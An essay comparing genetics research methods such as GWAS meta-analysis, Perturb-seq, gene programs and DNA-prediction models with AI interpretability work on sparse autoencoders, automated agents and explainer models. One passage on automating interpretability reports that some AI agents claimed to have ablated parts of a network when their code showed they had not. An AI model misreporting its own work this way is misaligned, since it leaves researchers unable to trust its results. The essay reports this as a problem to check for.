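Once geneticists knew that most effects were tiny, they also knew that few laboratories could detect them alone. Consortia solved this by combining the results of many studies. Each team calculates a variant's slope, β, in its own sample, along with the standard error, SE. The teams then average the slopes and give more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled β = Σ wᵢβᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

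Suppose 30 teams each find an effect exactly one standard error from zero. No team could distinguish the effect from chance using its own data. When the teams pool their results, the effect is √30 = 5.48 standard errors from zero, just past the 5.45 that the GWAS threshold requires. They need to share only their slopes and standard errors, not anyone's DNA.

Sample sizes grew quickly. In the meta-analyses that Chen and colleagues used, research on cholesterol and other blood fats grew from 8,816 people to 188,577 over four rounds, and research on height grew from about 134,000 to about 695,000. The latest height study included 5.4 million. Biobanks also began to collect data that anyone with a suitable project could use. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people at 22 centres between 2006 and 2010, and linked their DNA to health measurements and questionnaires. The team that tested the depression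 genes in 2019 relied heavily on this data, so biobanks have helped researchers reject old claims as well as make new ones.

Interpretability researchers share models, lists of features and software. Korznikov and colleagues built their test almost entirely from shared parts, including open models from Google and Meta, a public collection of text, an open-source library for training SAEs, and the SAEBench tests. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single processor. Heap and colleagues could include untrained networks because the makers of Pythia had published copies of their models from before training began. inneratom-ai could use 23 models to recheck Goodfire's claims about neurons because all 23 were open.

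But geneticists pool results in a different sense. A variant is at the same place in everyone's DNA, so they can average its slopes from 30 studies. Neuron 1,234 in one model has no counterpart in a model from another company, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations share only some of their features. Researchers who study one model also don't need more samples from other laboratories, because they can run as many prompts as they like. Shared resources instead let them check one another's work and compare methods on the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes standard measures of effect size and shared recordings of activations, so that later researchers could combine results across studies.

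Shared resources can also narrow a field. Geneticists collected most of their early data from people of European ancestry, and the resulting polygenic scores worked less well for everyone else. Much of the published research on SAEs uses Gemma 2 2B, and some of the findings did not hold even for a small Pythia model. The developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can't check results about those models.

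### Switching down every gene

A GWAS can link thousands of variants to a trait without revealing what the nearby genes do. Biologists used to learn this by disabling a few genes at a time. Perturb-seq lets them disable thousands in a single experiment. Researchers give a large pool of cells a mixture of guides, short pieces of RNA that each direct a blocking protein to one gene. They then sequence each cell's RNA separately to see which guide the cell received and how active its other genes are.

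Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, did this for 9,866 genes, all those active in a line of leukaemia cells. Including two smaller experiments, they analysed more than 2.5 million cells. Of the 9,608 perturbations tested, 2,987 (about 31%) detectably changed the overall activity of other genes, compared with 1.9% among control cells, whose guides did not target any gene. If 1.9% of the tested perturbations were also false alarms, they would account for about 180 of the 2,987 apparent effects, or 6%.

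The experiment also gave clues about genes whose function nobody knew. Disabling genes that work together tends to cause similar changes. For pairs of genes whose proteins form a complex, the typical correlation between these changes was 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Replogle and colleagues picked ten little-studied genes that, when disabled, had effects similar to those of genes involved in making ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins. When they disabled each one in a separate experiment, nine of the ten affected ribosome production.

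Returns can rise with scale in an experiment like this. Perturbing 100 genes allows 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons between pairs, and perturbing 9,866 allows about 48.7 million. The number of comparisons grows nearly 10,000-fold, while the cost grows about 100-fold. Most comparisons are uninformative, but each newly perturbed gene can help identify genes perturbed earlier.

The results depended on the kind of cell, though. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on the same leukaemia cells at a different time, the relationships between perturbations matched closely, with a correlation of 0.82. In retinal cells, the correlation with the leukaemia results was only 0.37, so a complete map of one type of cell is a limited guide to another.

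Interpretability researchers can already make exact changes to any part of a network. They lack the time to plan millions of experiments and make sense of the results, so they have started to give this work to AI agents. Goodfire's agents experiment on single neurons and describe them. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability is likely to make progress because computers can check much of the work, for example by testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity. It also argues that automation is likely to help less with safety problems that have no clear objective to check against.

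Checking is harder when an agent writes up a whole investigation. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, presents a system called MechEvalAgent that checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Some agents claimed to have removed parts of a network, but their code showed that they hadn't. The speaker warns that the field doesn't yet have good tools for evaluating the agents that do the checking.

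Perturb-seq suggests two safeguards for automated studies of neural networks. The first is to check that each intervention worked. Perturb-seq does this with the same sequencing that measures the perturbation's effects. In the leukaemia cells, activity of the targeted gene typically fell by 85.5%, and the researchers could exclude genes where the guides had failed. An automated study could likewise record every activation an agent changes and reject any claim without a matching record. The second is to include controls, as Perturb-seq does with its control guides. If agents also received some features that do nothing, without being told which ones, the share of these to which they assigned a function would show how often they invent one.

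The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that something is wrong. Its example is a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical AI. The doctor needs a faithful account, in medical terms, of what in the model led to the prediction, rather than a case for trusting it. Researchers could test an explanation by giving doctors some wrong predictions and measuring how many more errors they catch with the explanation than without it.

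### From thousands of genes to sixty programs

Even a perfect list of which genes affect which others would be too long for anyone to understand. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) therefore grouped genes into programs, sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together. They used Replogle and colleagues' data on leukaemia cells, which closely resemble the cells that develop into red blood cells. Of the 468 traits they compared, only those involving red blood cells and their precursors showed a clear genetic connection to this cell type.

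One trait Ota and colleagues chose was the average amount of haemoglobin per red blood cell. A GWAS had found 634 separate signals for it. To find the direction of each gene's effect, they used rare variants that break the gene to estimate γ, the change in the trait in people who carry one broken copy. From the Perturb-seq data they took β, the effect of disabling one gene on the activity of another gene or a whole program.

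They first checked that the two kinds of data agree. *HBA1* codes for part of haemoglobin, so a gene that increases the activity of *HBA1* should also increase haemoglobin per cell. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven seemed to affect *HBA1*, all in the predicted direction. If the directions were random, the chance of all seven matching would be 1 in 128.

They then sorted the genes into 60 programs and calculated two quantities for each. The average γ of the genes in a program measures how much the program affects the trait. The correlation between β and γ across all the genes that regulate the program shows whether increasing its activity raises or lowers the trait. The program for making haemoglobin and five programs involved in cell division stood out on both. For some other programs, the two quantities seemed to imply opposite effects on the trait, so genes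 don't simply turn a whole program up or down.

Programs could give the peripheral genes in the omnigenic model an explanation that they share. Whether this shortens the explanation depends on how many traits use the same programs. Describing the effect of 9,498 genes on each of T traits takes 9,498T numbers. Going through programs takes 9,498 × 60 numbers to connect genes to programs and 60T to connect programs to traits:

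9,498T = 569,880 + 60T, so T ≈ 60

The programs make the full description longer when there are fewer than about 60 traits, but with 468 they would make it about seven times shorter. This count is crude because many of the connections from genes to programs are probably close to zero, and programs may not carry all of a gene's effect.

So far the evidence for wide reuse is mixed. The leukaemia data revealed almost nothing about the genetics of some other blood cells, such as lymphocytes. But they helped explain levels of IGF-1, a growth hormone signal, apparently because many kinds of cell share the genes that control cell division. Some programs may therefore work for many traits, while others may need a new experiment in the right type of cell.

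Interpretability researchers already group features, but usually by hand and for a single prompt, as when Ameisen and colleagues merged three features for the word "digital". To get a closer counterpart to gene programs, they could perturb thousands of features across many prompts, group those with similar effects, and test whether the groups predict behaviour on new prompts. Matryoshka SAEs produce broad features automatically, but these aren't necessarily the right ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs found somewhat more of the moderately common features than other designs did, but missed some of the most common ones.

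Researchers can also test a coarse description. They copy a group's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, and check whether the answer changes as the description predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this test can mislead when researchers choose the groups too flexibly, because a good enough search can make almost any description fit, even in a random network. Forming the groups by simple rules and running the test on random networks too would reduce that danger.

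### Predictors that need explaining themselves

Each of the genome's three billion letters can change in three ways. Biologists can't test all nine billion changes in the laboratory, so they increasingly use AI models to predict the results. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, including how active genes are, how cells cut and join their RNA, and where proteins attach. To estimate the effect of a change, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without it and compare the predictions.

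*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* includes an independent check of AlphaGenome. The researchers tested 166 variants in active stretches of DNA and found that 29 changed the activity. AlphaGenome predicted a marked effect of some kind for 18 of these 29, but also for 64 of the 137 that made no difference. So 22% of the variants it flagged changed the activity, compared with 17% of all those tested. The experiment measured pieces of DNA outside their usual place in the genome, which is not quite what AlphaGenome predicts, so this result may understate how useful the model is.

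Other models try to predict what will happen when researchers perturb a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. In one test the models saw the results of boosting 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and had to predict the results for 62 more pairs. The simplest useful rule adds up the two separate changes:

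activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Every deep-learning model had larger errors than this formula. The formula was hard to beat because only about 4% of the measurements differed detectably from it. But a more sophisticated model is useful mainly for predicting those exceptions, and none of the seven models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

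The models also didn't consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effects of perturbing genes that weren't perturbed in their training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the best results from a linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped much less.

Several other groups have reached similar conclusions. At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*). *Systema* tested ten datasets and found that averages did about as well as established models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a calibration method without a neural network did at least as well as deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells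 will respond to a known treatment. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as still open, because newer ways of scoring the predictions rate the large models more favorably.

Biologists could use an accurate predictor without knowing how it works, for example to choose which variants to test first. But the predictor doesn't by itself explain the cell, because nobody fully understands the network either. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, note that models that predict gene regulation from DNA give little direct insight into the mechanisms of regulation. Researchers have begun to train SAEs on such models and have found the same splitting and absorption as in language models. The five methods that Zhou and colleagues compared on DNA models also often disagreed. Orvieto (2026) answers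 "Perhaps not yet" to the question in his title, *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*

The exchange is still worthwhile in one respect, because experiments are much easier on a network than on a cell. Researchers can delete a stretch of DNA from a million virtual sequences and see what the model predicts. They then have to check both that their explanation fits the model and that the model fits the cell. Nagai and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing the model's predictions with laboratory perturbations and training the model on the results.

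In interpretability, the counterpart is a model trained to explain another model's activations. Heap and colleagues mention an early version from 2024, in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best available descriptions of neurons to write new descriptions cheaply. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further by describing whole activations in sentences. The explainer is as opaque as the model it explains, so readers can't verify an explanation by examining how the explainer produced it and have to test its claims instead.

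The problems in genetics suggest two tests for explainers. An explainer that gives equally rich descriptions of a random network is probably describing the text rather than the computation. An explainer should also beat a simple baseline, such as a model that reads the prompt and guesses what the activations represent. Since perturbation data helped biological predictors more than ordinary data did, explainers might also improve if researchers trained them on the results of interventions, though nobody yet knows how well this would work.

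### Which responses carry over best

Geneticists' stricter standards carry over best as controls on untrained networks. Interpretability also produces results that look convincing but don't survive a fair comparison, which is the problem stricter statistics were meant to solve in genetics. Anyone can randomise the weights of an open model, which gives interpretability a better control than geneticists ever had, since nobody can grow a person with a random genome. The significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't carry over, because it comes from the number of variants in the genome and interpretability has no equally standard test to apply it to.

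Perturbation at scale comes next. It suits networks better than cells, and comparing many perturbations could make each new one more informative. It ranks lower only because AI agents have to do much of the interpretation, and researchers can't yet rely on the agents to report their own experiments accurately.

Coarser descriptions are third, though they may eventually matter most. They are the only one of the five that directly shortens an explanation, which is necessary when a network has hundreds of thousands of active neurons. But the best example in genetics covers only three traits, all related to red blood cells, and no one has shown that a fixed set of modules can explain many different behaviours in a large language model.

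Pooled data ranks fourth. Open models and tools have made mistakes much easier to catch, but the huge samples that transformed genetics solved a shortage that interpretability doesn't have. Learned predictors come last. In biology, they don't yet reliably beat simple formulas at predicting the effects of perturbations, and a successful one would still give researchers another network to explain.

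Some of what helped geneticists has no counterpart in AI interpretability. Chance largely determines which of a parent's two versions of a variant a child inherits, so inheritance works like a natural experiment. Geneticists use this in Mendelian randomization, which *An Integrative Genetic Strategy for Identifying Causal Genes at Quantitative Trait Loci* describes as a common method for testing causes. Suppose a variant lowers cholesterol by 5% and the risk of heart disease by 10%. If it affects the heart only through cholesterol, each 1% reduction in cholesterol lowers the risk by about 2%. Training doesn't shuffle parts between networks this way. Two networks that start from different random weights differ almost everywhere, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one part.

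Interpretability researchers can usually intervene directly instead of relying on natural experiments. But when they force an activation to an unusual value, the network may behave in a way it never would on an ordinary prompt. Natural experiments in genetics have the advantage of involving versions of genes that people have lived with for decades.

Geneticists also study something that changes little. They could combine height data from 2010 with data from 2022 because the variants and most of their effects had not changed. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model within months.
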